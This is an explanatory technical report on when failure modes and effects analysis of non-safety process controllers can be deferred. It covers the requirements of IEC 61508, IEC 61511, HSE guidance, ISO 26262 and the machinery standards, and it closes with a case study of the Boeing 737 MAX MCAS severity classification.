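# Deciding whether to postpone failure analysis for controllers that are not the safety system

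## Controllers, safety layers and failure analysis

Many industrial plants, vehicles and machines have two separate sets of automatic controls. One set runs the process continuously, holding a temperature, a speed or a liquid level where the operators want it. The other acts only when a measurement passes a dangerous limit, by closing a valve, opening a vent or stopping a motor. Engineers keep the two apart so that a fault in the process controls does not also disable the protection.

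Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to find such faults before they happen. The analyst records how each piece of equipment can fail and what the failure would do to the whole system. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page for defence projects, and NASA used it during the Apollo programme. It is systematic but slow, so a team that has already paid for separate protection has good reason to ask whether the controller that runs the process also needs an FMEA, or at least whether it needs one now.

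The argument for postponing failure analysis of a controller is that if the safety system works whatever the controller does, a controller failure leads only to some lost production. But the two systems may share a power supply or a sensor, in which case one fault could disable both. A controller that fails often enough will also eventually fail on a day when the safety system does.

### The controller and the safety layer

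Industries use different names for the control system and the safety system. In chemicals, oil and gas, the basic process control system (BPCS) runs the plant and the safety instrumented system (SIS) protects it. HSE's *Functional safety*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the BPCS as the instruments, valves and computers that control a plant in normal operation. The SIS consists of sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that detect a dangerous condition and bring the plant to a safe state. EEMUA's *Basic Process Control System*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, excludes from the BPCS any safety instrumented function with a claimed safety integrity level of 1 or more (a grading explained below).

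American nuclear engineers make the same distinction in different terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-47* separates "safety-related protection systems", which shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling, from "non-safety-related control systems", which hold pressure and temperature within limits. *Approval of Task Action Plan (TAP) A-47* (Hanauer, 1982), an internal memorandum of the same agency, uses the term "non-safety grade control systems". This report uses *non-safety controller* and *safety layer* for all of these. A non-safety controller runs the process in normal operation and gets no credit as a safety function. The safety layer is the separate equipment that performs the safety functions.

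"Non-safety" describes the safety credit that engineers give a controller, and a controller with that label can still matter to safety. HSE notes that designers normally build a basic process control system (BPCS) for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents, but that its failure can often lead to accidents. The NRC says much the same about nuclear control systems. Operators do not rely on them for any safety function during or after an accident, yet they control processes that could affect how the plant behaves.

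According to the 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, one reason to build separate control and safety systems, rather than have one computer do both jobs, is to reduce common-cause and systematic failures. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables two or more items relied on as independent, such as a fire in a cabinet that houses both systems. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do, even on new hardware.

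Not every machine has a safety system separate from its controller. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter of university lecture notes, points out that safety in many machines and railway signalling systems depends on control functions that operate continuously in normal service. The safety standards cover these functions, and engineers cannot exempt the controller that performs them from analysis on the ground that something else provides the safety.

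### A reactor as the running example

One example is a stirred tank in which a liquid feed reacts and gives off heat. A controller reads the temperature in the tank and sets the flow of feed into it and the flow of coolant through a jacket around it. A separate high-temperature trip has its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve in the feed line. The trip closes that valve when the temperature passes a fixed limit. It does nothing else, and the controller cannot override it.

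The danger is thermal runaway, which begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it (European Commission, *MAHBulletin*, 2016). Heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises linearly, so the gap widens once production overtakes removal. The bulletin, which reviews 90 accidents, lists failure of the vessel's cooling system as the most frequent cause. In this reactor, the non-safety controller controls the cooling.

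The reaction continues after the feed shuts off because the tank still holds unreacted material. If cooling is lost, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of that material. The trip therefore protects the reactor only if its limit is low enough and the tank never holds too much unreacted feed. In one accident described in the bulletin, an operator apparently loaded a resin reactor with about 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient when the recipe called for 20. The vessel had a safety valve, but it was too small for the runaway that followed. The vessel burst and three people died. This was a human error, but a controller that feeds a reactor wrongly could leave the same kind of excess in the tank.

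A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, which in the reactor is the heat that the mixture can release. A *safety function*, such as closing the feed valve at high temperature, is an action that must work to bring a system to a safe state or keep it there when a specified hazard arises. A *demand* is an occasion on which the safety layer has to act, and the *demand rate* is the number of demands per year. A controller fault can cause a demand, but so can a failed coolant pump or an operator's mistake.

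The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the safety layer does not work when needed. A layer with a value of 0.005 fails on average once in 200 demands. The *safety integrity level* (SIL) grades safety functions from 1 to 4. In Lundteigen's table for functions with fewer than one demand a year, SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for hardware, software and working procedures, because a calculated probability does not capture every type of failure.

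### How an FMEA is done

The analyst first fixes the boundary of the system and then puts the same questions to every item inside it. The UK Ministry of Defence lists them: how the component can fail, what might cause that, what the effects could be, how serious they are, how anyone would detect the failure, and what safeguards exist against an accident. The answers go into a table, one row for each way of failing. Here is a row for the reactor, with the temperature sensor that serves the controller as the item:

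| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the system | Detection | Safeguard | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's temperature sensor | Reads too low | Drift, or a loose fitting | Controller cuts the coolant; the tank runs hotter than the display shows | Comparison with the trip's own sensor | High-temperature trip shuts the feed | Critical if the trip also fails |

In that row, the operators' display does not help with detection, since it shows the same false reading that the controller received. The safeguard is the trip. Many other rows for this controller would list the same safeguard, so a team may wonder what the next hundred rows would add. But the trip works as a safeguard here only because it has its own sensor. If the designers had saved money by having the two systems share a sensor, the same drift would have affected both, and the safeguard column would be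 empty.

Some engineers also rank the failures by severity and probability and call the analysis FMECA, with a C for criticality. Duphily (2009) observes in *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* that the distinction between the names FMEA and FMECA has blurred in practice.

The sensor row belongs to a *component FMEA*, which starts with parts such as sensors, circuit cards, power supplies and sometimes single transistors. A *functional FMEA* starts with what the controller is supposed to deliver and lists only wrong outputs, whatever their cause. For the reactor, these would include too little coolant, too much feed, a late command, and a command that stays frozen while the temperature changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* describes a similar method, in which the analyst considers the absence, degraded or incorrect operation,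 and mistiming of each function in every phase of use. The same failure can have very different consequences in different phases. In its example, an aircraft that loses its brakes without warning on landing runs off the end of the runway at high speed, while the same loss during taxiing causes a low-speed bump.

This analysis needs only a description of functions, so a team can do it before anyone has chosen between hardware, software and a human operator. In principle, it also applies to a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation.

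A drawback of a functional FMEA is that it can only be as good as its list of outputs. Duphily works through a functional and a part-level FMEA for one piece of spacecraft equipment, a motor that unfolds a solar array or an antenna. The motor has a main and a backup winding, each with its own drive electronics. In the functional table, the electronic drive has a single failure mode, that it fails to meet its output requirements. The rating is mild because the spacecraft switches to the backup, though it loses its redundancy. The part-level table includes a shorted transistor in the same drive, which keeps the drive's output on. The winding may then overheat, and the heat may reach the backup winding beside it. This failure gets the worst rating, loss of mission, until someone has checked the thermal effect.

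The example shows how easily a vague entry like "fails to meet requirements" can hide the dangerous case behind a harmless one. It does not prove that only a part-level study finds such cases, because a better functional table would have had a line for "output stays on", and the guide's commentary on the table raises that question. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly warns that the list of hazards may be incomplete if the functional description omits subsidiary or non-obvious functions.

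In a component FMEA, analysts generally consider failures one at a time, so they may miss two faults that cause damage together. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that the human and external influences behind most accidents do not usually appear as failure modes.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process rather than the equipment. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand describe a multidisciplinary team that uses guide words, over a series of meetings, to look for every deviation from how the system should work. The team pairs words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with flow, pressure, temperature or level. For "more temperature" in the reactor, the team looks for anything that could cause it, such as lost coolant, excess feed or a wrong recipe.

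### Three decisions that go by the name of deferral

Analysts who do a full component FMEA write many rows that produce nothing useful. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this perhaps the worst drawback of the technique, and finds it most burdensome in large systems with a fair amount of redundancy. Duphily reports that buyers and contractors often argue hotly over the scope of the analysis because it consumes so many resources. The buyer wants every risk identified down to the smallest part, and the contractor wants to stop earlier. The decision to defer comes out of that argument, but a team that says it has "deferred the FMEA" may have decided any of three things.

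A project may decide never to do a failure analysis of its controller because the engineers judge that the controller's failures cannot matter enough. This omission can be respectable if somebody writes down the reason. Hanauer's plan for reviewing nuclear control systems allowed reviewers to drop a system whose failure seemed too unimportant to warrant further study, provided that they documented the basis for dropping it.

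The team may instead intend to do the FMEA after the design settles, since nobody can analyse a controller's parts before choosing them. Duphily accepts analysis at the functional level until the design is mature enough to identify specific hardware, and expects the part-level work to follow. Waiting beyond that point gets expensive. An early correction may take some coordination and a change on paper, but once the hardware exists, a correction is extremely costly, if it is still possible. Guidance on timing is not entirely consistent, even within one page. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that the designer do the analysis in parallel with development, but also describes the late design, test and manufacturing stage as the time when engineers use it most effectively.

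The remaining option is to replace the detailed analysis with a coarser one. Duphily's guide has a decision chart for this choice in spacecraft electronics. A new electronic component always gets functional and interface analyses. It gets a part-level FMEA only if it fires explosive devices, contains internal redundancy, or has hard-wired circuits that detect and isolate faults. Otherwise, the chart marks the part-level FMEA "not needed". Redundancy and fault detection are presumably on the list because a small fault there can defeat a backup that is assumed to work in the coarser analysis.

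Deferral means postponing the detailed FMEA or replacing it with a coarser analysis. Omitting the analysis altogether needs a separate justification, and standards set conditions on leaving a controller outside the safety function. Postponement easily becomes omission: if the later FMEA has no date and no owner, the plant starts up without it even though nobody decided that it should. For the reactor, the team could defensibly defer the component FMEA by listing the wrong coolant and feed commands now, checking each one against the trip, and scheduling the FMEA for the week after it has chosen the controller's hardware, with a named person responsible.

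## What standards require before a controller is left outside the safety function

International standards set conditions that a controller must meet before a team can treat it as non-safety. A controller that fails them has to meet the requirements for a safety system. The most general conditions are in IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it as a base for sector standards such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

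### The four conditions of IEC 61508

The conditions apply when a controller's failures can place demands on the safety layer and the designers do not want to designate the controller as safety-related. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, lists them in clause 7.5.2.4:

1. The engineers have evidence for the dangerous failure rate they claim. It can be operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment.
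2. The rate they claim is no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
3. They determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the controller and take them into account when they specify the safety requirements.
4. The controller is separate and independent from the safety layer and from any other measures that reduce the risk.

The second condition sets a minimum dangerous failure rate that engineers may assume for the controller, whereas standards usually set a maximum. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 11 years. A team may therefore assume that its controller fails dangerously once a year, but not once in 50 years.

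The limit comes from how the standard grades systems that work continuously. Their SIL depends on dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand, and SIL 1 runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Claiming a rate below 10⁻⁵ therefore means claiming SIL 1 performance or better, which the draft reserves for systems that meet the SIL 1 requirements. Designers sometimes want an unusually reliable controller, for instance to reduce demands on a safety layer that already needs very high integrity. The draft allows this, but the controller becomes safety-related once the claimed rate drops below the limit.

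If a team cannot meet all four conditions, it must designate the controller as safety-related, at a level that depends on the failure rate the team claims for it. This leaves a gap for a controller that shares parts with the trip but has only an ordinary claimed failure rate. It fails the fourth condition, but its rate is too high for even SIL 1. The practical answer is presumably to separate the two systems.

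The number 7.5.2.4 comes from the first edition, which IEC published in 1998. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), keeps the overall safety requirements in clause 7.5, but the revision was thorough, so a sub-clause citation should name the edition. A third edition had not appeared by October 2026. The catalogue entry for IEC (2026) lists it as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The entry's list of significant changes includes artificial intelligence, human factors and security, but does not mention the four conditions. The changes in the committee draft, IEC (2025), include clause renumbering, so the sub-clause number may change again.

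IEC (2010) also exempts small risks, where a single system can reduce the risk enough on its own and the safety function needs less than SIL 1. The reactor would not qualify if its trip needs SIL 1 or higher.

### Knowing the failure modes without a component FMEA

The third condition matters most for the decision to postpone failure analysis. Engineers have to know the controller's dangerous failure modes, but IEC does not prescribe a component FMEA or any other method for finding them. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reproduces IEC's plain-language summary of the conditions for the company's customers, and that summary doesn't name a method either. For the hazard analysis before this step, IEC accepts qualitative or quantitative techniques. How far to take them depends on the hazards and their consequences, good practice in the sector,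 the law, the size of the risk, and whether accurate data exist.

A functional FMEA is probably the most direct way to meet the condition, since the wrong outputs it lists are failure modes. For the reactor, the list of wrong coolant and feed commands would be enough.

A HAZOP identifies the same faults by starting from the process. When the team discusses "less flow" in the coolant line, they should find that the controller can cause it by closing the valve. But teams can easily write "control loop failure" as the cause without asking whether the valve closed, froze or moved at the wrong time. A HAZOP meets the condition only if someone records those differences where they matter.

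Fault tree analysis starts with the harmful event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, so it is good at finding parts that the controller and the trip share. It is less suited to discovering failure modes, because analysts draw a tree only for an event they have already thought of.

A bounding analysis assumes the worst output the controller can produce, whatever the cause. It could cover many failure modes at once, but an assessor might still ask for a list of them, because the condition is to determine the modes, not just to survive them. The analysis also has to identify the worst output correctly. A fully shut valve is an obvious candidate, but in some processes a valve that keeps moving may be more dangerous.

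In an example from IEC, an early hazard analysis of a valve finds that it can fail dangerously in two ways, open or closed. When engineers later analyse the detailed design of the control system, they discover that the valve can also oscillate, which starts a new sequence of events that leads to harm.

In the reactor, an oscillating coolant valve could chill the tank for a while, so that the feed reacts slowly and builds up, and then let it warm again. The trip would still close the feed valve at the temperature limit, but by then the tank might hold more unreacted material than the designers assumed when they set that limit. The trip could therefore work as built and still fail to prevent a runaway. The team might address this by specifying a lower temperature limit or a second trip on the amount of feed, but it can do so only if it knows about the failure mode.

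The example also shows that a team must identify some failure modes before it specifies the trip, because they feed into the specification of the safety requirements. The team cannot find all of them that early, so the draft requires a further hazard analysis if later decisions change the basis for earlier ones. It also requires the team to keep the results up to date until the plant closes. A team could meet these rules by doing a functional analysis now and returning to it after detailed design. It would have to reopen the analysis if the detailed design had changed what the controller can do.

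A team does not need a component FMEA to support the failure rate either. A reliability analysis is one of three acceptable sources of evidence, and a team with good operating records for the same type of controller can use those instead. The team still needs the list of failure modes, because ten years of records from other plants might support the claim that dangerous failures are rare without showing what the controller does to this reactor when one happens.

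### How a regulator reads the conditions

HSE, the British regulator, applies much the same rules. Its guidance on control systems accompanies the manual for assessing safety reports from major-hazard sites, and dates from when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts. HSE advises companies there to design, operate and maintain even their non-safety controllers properly.

The guidance goes further where a controller's failures can raise the demand rate on the safety layer. HSE then expects the designers to have "considered" the controller's failure rates and failure modes, and to have kept the controller independent and separate. This is looser than IEC 61508, which calls for determining every reasonably foreseeable failure mode, but HSE is more explicit about its concern that more demands give the safety layer more occasions to fail. HSE does not ask for an FMEA by name here.

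HSE considers a continuously operating control system safety-related if the company claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour *in order to demonstrate a tolerable risk*. On that reading, a plant can leave a very reliable controller outside the safety function, as long as the safety case does not depend on that reliability.

HSE similarly treats an alarm system, including the operator who answers it, as safety-related if a company claims that the alarm and operator together will fail less than once in ten demands. HSE gives one failure in ten as the typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred as the best that exceptional care might achieve.

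The guidance allows a protective system to share a component, a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew with the controller, but HSE then expects the company to define how it achieves independence and to consider common-cause failures adequately. For the reactor, the team might write a page explaining why losing the power supply would close the feed valve and could not hold it open. This is a small piece of failure analysis, but the team cannot defer it with the rest because it supports the claim that the controller is separate.

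IEC sets stricter requirements for treating several protective measures as independent of one another. The measures must work on different principles, use different types of equipment, be physically separate, and have no operating, maintenance or test procedures in common. They must also share no part or service whose failure could cause them all to fail dangerously. If the measures don't meet every requirement, the team can still show by analysis that the chance of a shared failure is low enough. These requirements apply to protective measures, not the ordinary controller, but they would also make a reasonable checklist for the fourth condition.

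### The floor in process plants

Process engineers mostly encounter the 10⁻⁵ limit in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The team takes an event that could start an accident, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails. If the result is too high, the plant needs more or better protection. Controller failure is one of the most common starting events.

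Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 forbids the team to assume that a basic process control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour. In a Kenexis podcast transcript, Ed Marszal, president of the process safety consultancy, says most operating companies round this to 0.1 per year and write it into a corporate standard. Marszal, who has served since 1994 on ISA 84, the American committee for IEC 61511, says the clause draws more questions and complaints than any other.

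The arithmetic explains the complaints. Suppose the reactor team wants controller failures to cause a runaway no more than once in 2,000 years, and the trip is the only protection. At 0.1 controller failures per year, a rate nobody measured on this controller, the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2. If the team could assume one controller failure in 100 years, the trip could fail once in 20 demands, and SIL 1 would be enough.

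Marszal largely agrees that the number is too pessimistic. He points out that a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten failures a year at this rate, and he doubts that real plants have that many. His comparison may understate the pessimism, because the clause covers only dangerous failures. But his view is an experienced engineer's judgement, and he cites no failure data.

He gives several reasons for keeping the floor anyway. One is the boundary with SIL 1, which also explains the limit in IEC 61508. A company that claims a better rate should do the design, testing and paperwork that such a claim requires. Another is that the figure in a corporate standard is generic. The people who set it did not examine the particular loop, its parts or its service, so the figure has to allow for unreliable loops.

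The third reason is that plants often let staff change an ordinary control loop without the formal review that a change to the safety system would need. An operator may switch a loop to manual and forget to switch it back. If the process is then upset, the loop does not respond, although every component in it works. Hardware failure statistics would not include this kind of failure, and neither would a component FMEA that lists only broken parts. That is a good reason not to treat such an FMEA as proof that a controller has a failure rate below the floor.

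The floor helps a team that wants to defer failure analysis. If the team accepts a rate of one dangerous failure in ten years, it does not need a part-by-part analysis to justify a lower rate. If designing around that figure is too expensive, Marszal proposes a more detailed risk analysis and possibly a controller built to a SIL. The team can then no longer postpone the detailed work, because the safety case depends on it.

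The floor limits how low a failure rate designers can assume, but it does not guarantee that a controller will fail no more than 0.1 times per year. A badly tuned or poorly maintained one could fail every month. IEC's 2003 guidance on applying IEC 61511 therefore recommends that plants review the actual demand rate on the safety system and adjust the SIL if demands come more often than the designers assumed. IEC published a new edition of the guidance in 2016. Its 2026 pack of the series includes that edition and the 2016 text of the main part, which IEC amended in 2017.

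### When the controller also counts as protection

Plants often also program the ordinary controller to perform protective functions. IEC 61511 allows them some credit for this, even if they have not built the controller to the standard. Kenexis explains that, under clause 9.3.2, a basic control system may reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most, which assumes that it fails at least one in every ten times it is needed.

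Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A safety trip shuts off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time, and the interruption can spoil the product. Many companies therefore delay the trip and program the controller to turn the flame down to a minimum first. If the flow returns in time, the plant avoids a shutdown. This arrangement makes the plant safer, so companies want to count it as risk reduction.

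Clause 9.3.4 limits how many times a team can count the same control system in one accident scenario. The team may credit it with one protective action if the control system caused the problem, and two if something else did. When a pump fails, for instance, the team can count both the automatic turn-down and a high-temperature alarm that passes through the control system. When the flow controller fails, the team can count only one of them. Marszal adds that it probably cannot choose the turn-down, because that action uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

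He has analysed the two-use limit with fault trees and finds it sound if the two functions have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. They may share the central processor. Together they can then reach a risk reduction of 100. Adding a third function would not raise this to 1,000, because the shared processor would then dominate the result.

The limit still applies when a controller has a backup. Many control systems have a second controller on standby that takes over when the first fails. A note to clause 9.3.5 excludes the backup as an independent layer because the two controllers share a backplane, firmware and the mechanism that switches between them. The backup also takes over only if the system detects the fault, so it stays idle if the first controller sends wrong commands and the diagnostics miss the error.

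Clause 9.4 adds a check for common causes of failure among the protection layers and between those layers and the control system. Kenexis describes two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. They share no parts, but the same dirty fluid can plug both connections.

These rules make it harder to defer failure analysis for a controller that earns credit. Strictly, such a controller is no longer a non-safety controller, since the team now relies on it to reduce risk. To apply the rules, someone has to trace each function through particular sensors, cards and valves. This covers much of what a component FMEA would, and the team needs it before it can finish the LOPA. A team that wants to keep the option of deferring might do better to claim no credit for the turn-down and treat any risk reduction from it as extra.

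In the reactor, the controller could cut the feed when the temperature is a few degrees below the trip's limit. That might reduce the risk from a coolant pump failure by a factor of ten. It would not reduce the risk when the controller's own temperature sensor reads too low, because the controller would not detect that the tank was hot.

### Cars and machines

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers instead start from what a malfunction would do to the vehicle. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well the driver or others could control it. The ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or the label QM ("quality management"), which means the carmaker's normal quality processes are enough. Aviation engineers also start with the severity of a failure's effects.

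Unlike engineers in the process industries, automotive engineers do this rating without counting the safety mechanisms inside the system. If an engine controller could accelerate the car against the driver's wishes, they have to rate that hazard as if no monitor existed, so the controller cannot get the QM label just because a monitor would catch the fault.

Designers may divide the requirement between two elements. For the most demanding level, one permitted split gives ASIL D to the monitor and QM to the controller, which resembles pairing a trip with an ordinary process controller. But the split depends on showing that the two elements are sufficiently independent, which means looking for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one to the other.

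The standard has a narrower term, *freedom from interference*, which means that failures do not spread from one element to another. It matters most when QM software and safety software run on the same chip. The QM software might overwrite the safety software's memory, take up its processor time, or send it corrupted data. Engineers can protect against these failures with memory partitions, timing checks and message checks. If they cannot show freedom from interference, they have to develop the QM software to the same level as the safety software.

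Engineers need not claim a failure rate for a QM element, so there is no equivalent of the 10⁻⁵ floor. The QM label alone does not require a component FMEA either. Engineers still analyze how malfunctions affect the vehicle and how one element can disturb another, and they must rate the effects on the vehicle before they can justify the label.

For machinery, the boundary comes mainly from the scope of two standards, and a controller with no safety function falls outside both. *Safety of machinery* (IEC 62061, 2021) covers control systems that carry out safety functions on machines that are not carried by hand during use. IEC amended it for the second time in March 2026. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of control systems and grades them by performance level, from a to e.

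The hard part is deciding which functions those are. On a metal press, one controller may time the strokes while a separate interlock stops the press when someone opens the guard. The stroke controller is outside the safety function. But if the press has no guard and a worker reaches in to load parts between strokes, the stroke controller protects the worker's hands by holding the press still. It then performs a safety function, even though its program may be the same.

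### The requirements compared

| Regime | Failure rate | Failure modes | Separation | If the controller must do more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Claim no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, with evidence | Determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous modes, by any suitable method | Separate and independent from the safety layer | Designate it as safety-related, with a SIL that matches the claimed rate |
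| IEC 61511 | Assume no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour when the controller starts the event | Describe each hazardous event and the factors that contribute to it | Check for common causes between the controller and the protection layers | Credit a factor of ten at most per protective action, within the limits on double counting; build to a SIL for more |
| HSE guidance | Claim no better than 10⁻⁵ per hour | Consider the modes in design if failures can raise the demand rate | Independent and separate; explain anything shared | Treat it as safety-related |
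| ISO 26262 | No target for a QM element | Rate the effects of malfunctions on the vehicle | Freedom from interference; full independence if a monitor carries the ASIL | Develop it to an ASIL |
| IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 | No target for a controller outside their scope | Assess the machine's risks to find which functions are safety functions | Keep other functions from impairing the safety functions | Develop it to a SIL or performance level |

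## Severity classification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Many engineers decide how much failure analysis a controller needs by asking how much harm a malfunction could do. Carmakers do this when they assign an ASIL or the QM label. Aircraft manufacturers similarly sort malfunctions into classes by severity, and the class determines how rare the failure must be and how closely they have to examine its causes. This saves a great deal of work, because malfunctions with mild effects need no part-by-part study. But the team chooses the class before it does the detailed analysis that might show the class to be wrong.

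The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a wrong severity classification. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software in normal flight as "major", one level below the classes that call for an FMEA. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

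### The aviation categories

Aircraft engineers assign the severity class in a *functional hazard assessment*. They take each function, ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and rate the effect. Like a functional FMEA, this requires no knowledge of the parts. The definitions and targets below come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash.

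| Class | Effect on the aircraft and crew | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | FMEA and fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | May be "probable" | Not required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | Not required |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to do its tasks accurately or completely | 10⁻⁷ | Required |
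| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | Required |

The limit for a major failure is the same number as the floor in IEC 61508, but it is a maximum, so aircraft engineers must show that a major failure is at least that rare. Boeing worked to 10⁻⁵, but KNKT also quotes a stricter target of 10⁻⁷ for major failures, from a 1988 circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that had only three severity classes.

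The choice between "major" and "hazardous" depends partly on whether the pilots can be relied on to cope with the failure. In a major failure they are busier but still cope. A team that starts by assuming that the pilots will respond correctly has therefore largely decided on "major" already.

Engineers can still analyse a major failure in depth, and KNKT notes that they sometimes do when a complex failure depends on a single chain of equipment. MCAS would have been a reasonable candidate, since it relied on one sensor.

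### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an aircraft stalls if it gets too large. MCAS countered the tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

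The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Pilots could reverse its action with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing did its first hazard assessment of MCAS in late 2012, with pilots in a full-motion simulator. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, rather than simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots recovered by pulling back on the control column. Boeing rated two malfunctions as major: an unintended activation up to the 0.6-degree limit, and one equal to three seconds of runaway trim.

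Seattle Times reporter Gates wrote in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did no FMEA or fault tree for MCAS for the safety assessment it sent to the FAA. He drew on 43 slides that Boeing presented to the agency in December 2018.

KNKT's final report largely confirms this. It says that the severity class did not require an FMEA or a fault tree, and that Boeing therefore did no specific fault tree for unintended MCAS activation. It implies, but does not state, that there was no FMEA either, by describing what one "would have been able to identify". The finding applies only to MCAS. Boeing's safety analysis of the wider stabiliser trim system includes both an FMEA and a fault tree, so a system's safety file can look complete and still leave out one function.

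KNKT reports that Boeing gave the same malfunction a more severe rating, hazardous, in the "operational" flight envelope, which goes beyond normal flight. According to Gates, this rating applied to an extreme, high-speed banked turn. Under the rule in the table, a hazardous rating calls for an FMEA and a fault tree, and it usually leads designers to compare at least two sensors.

Boeing used a calculation to justify not using the second sensor. It put the chance of a MAX being in such a turn at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of the malfunction at less than 1 in 100,000. The product is less than 1 in 100 million, well below the hazardous limit of 1 in 10 million. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said that discounting the risk in this way "is not a standard industry approach". Boeing told Gates that it was an accepted method.

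The multiplication is correct if the turn and the malfunction are independent. The objection is that the rarity of the turn should not be counted at all. An FAA safety engineer, who spoke to Gates anonymously, compared the turn to ice on an engine. Even if only one flight in 500 meets ice, the engineer said, the probability of a failure is calculated as if the ice is there, because sooner or later it will be.

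### The assumptions behind the class

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing expected them to then trim away the force on the control column at once, and to follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. Under FAA guidance, it assumed they would respond within three seconds. The rating also depended on MCAS being able to move the stabiliser only a little, and on repeated activations being no worse than a single one.

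Flight tests during development showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised its authority limit at those speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser can move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could now move it the full distance.

Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment and kept the severity class. It reasoned that the high-speed case was more severe and that the limit at high speed had barely changed. KNKT contradicts itself on whether pilots tested the new low-speed limit in the simulator. It describes a test that Boeing rated as minor, but elsewhere finds that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees.

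In June 2016, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and concluded that it would be no worse than a single activation, because the flight crew would trim out each one. Gates reports that the discussion appears in an internal email summary but not in the formal certification papers.

### What happened on the flights

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, which met the three-second assumption, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. On the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. KNKT considers this delay understandable, since the pilots were reacting to the force on the column and did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing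 had left it out of the flight manuals with the FAA's agreement.

Pulling back on the column normally stops an automatic nose-down movement on a 737. Boeing had designed this cutoff not to work while MCAS was operating, because it would have prevented MCAS from functioning as intended.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept control for most of that time by trimming after each activation, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

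A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before, and landed safely. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and cut off its electric power. This took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, even with a third pilot in the cockpit who warned them that the aircraft was diving. The pilots did provide protection on that flight, but Boeing had counted on them to do so within seconds.

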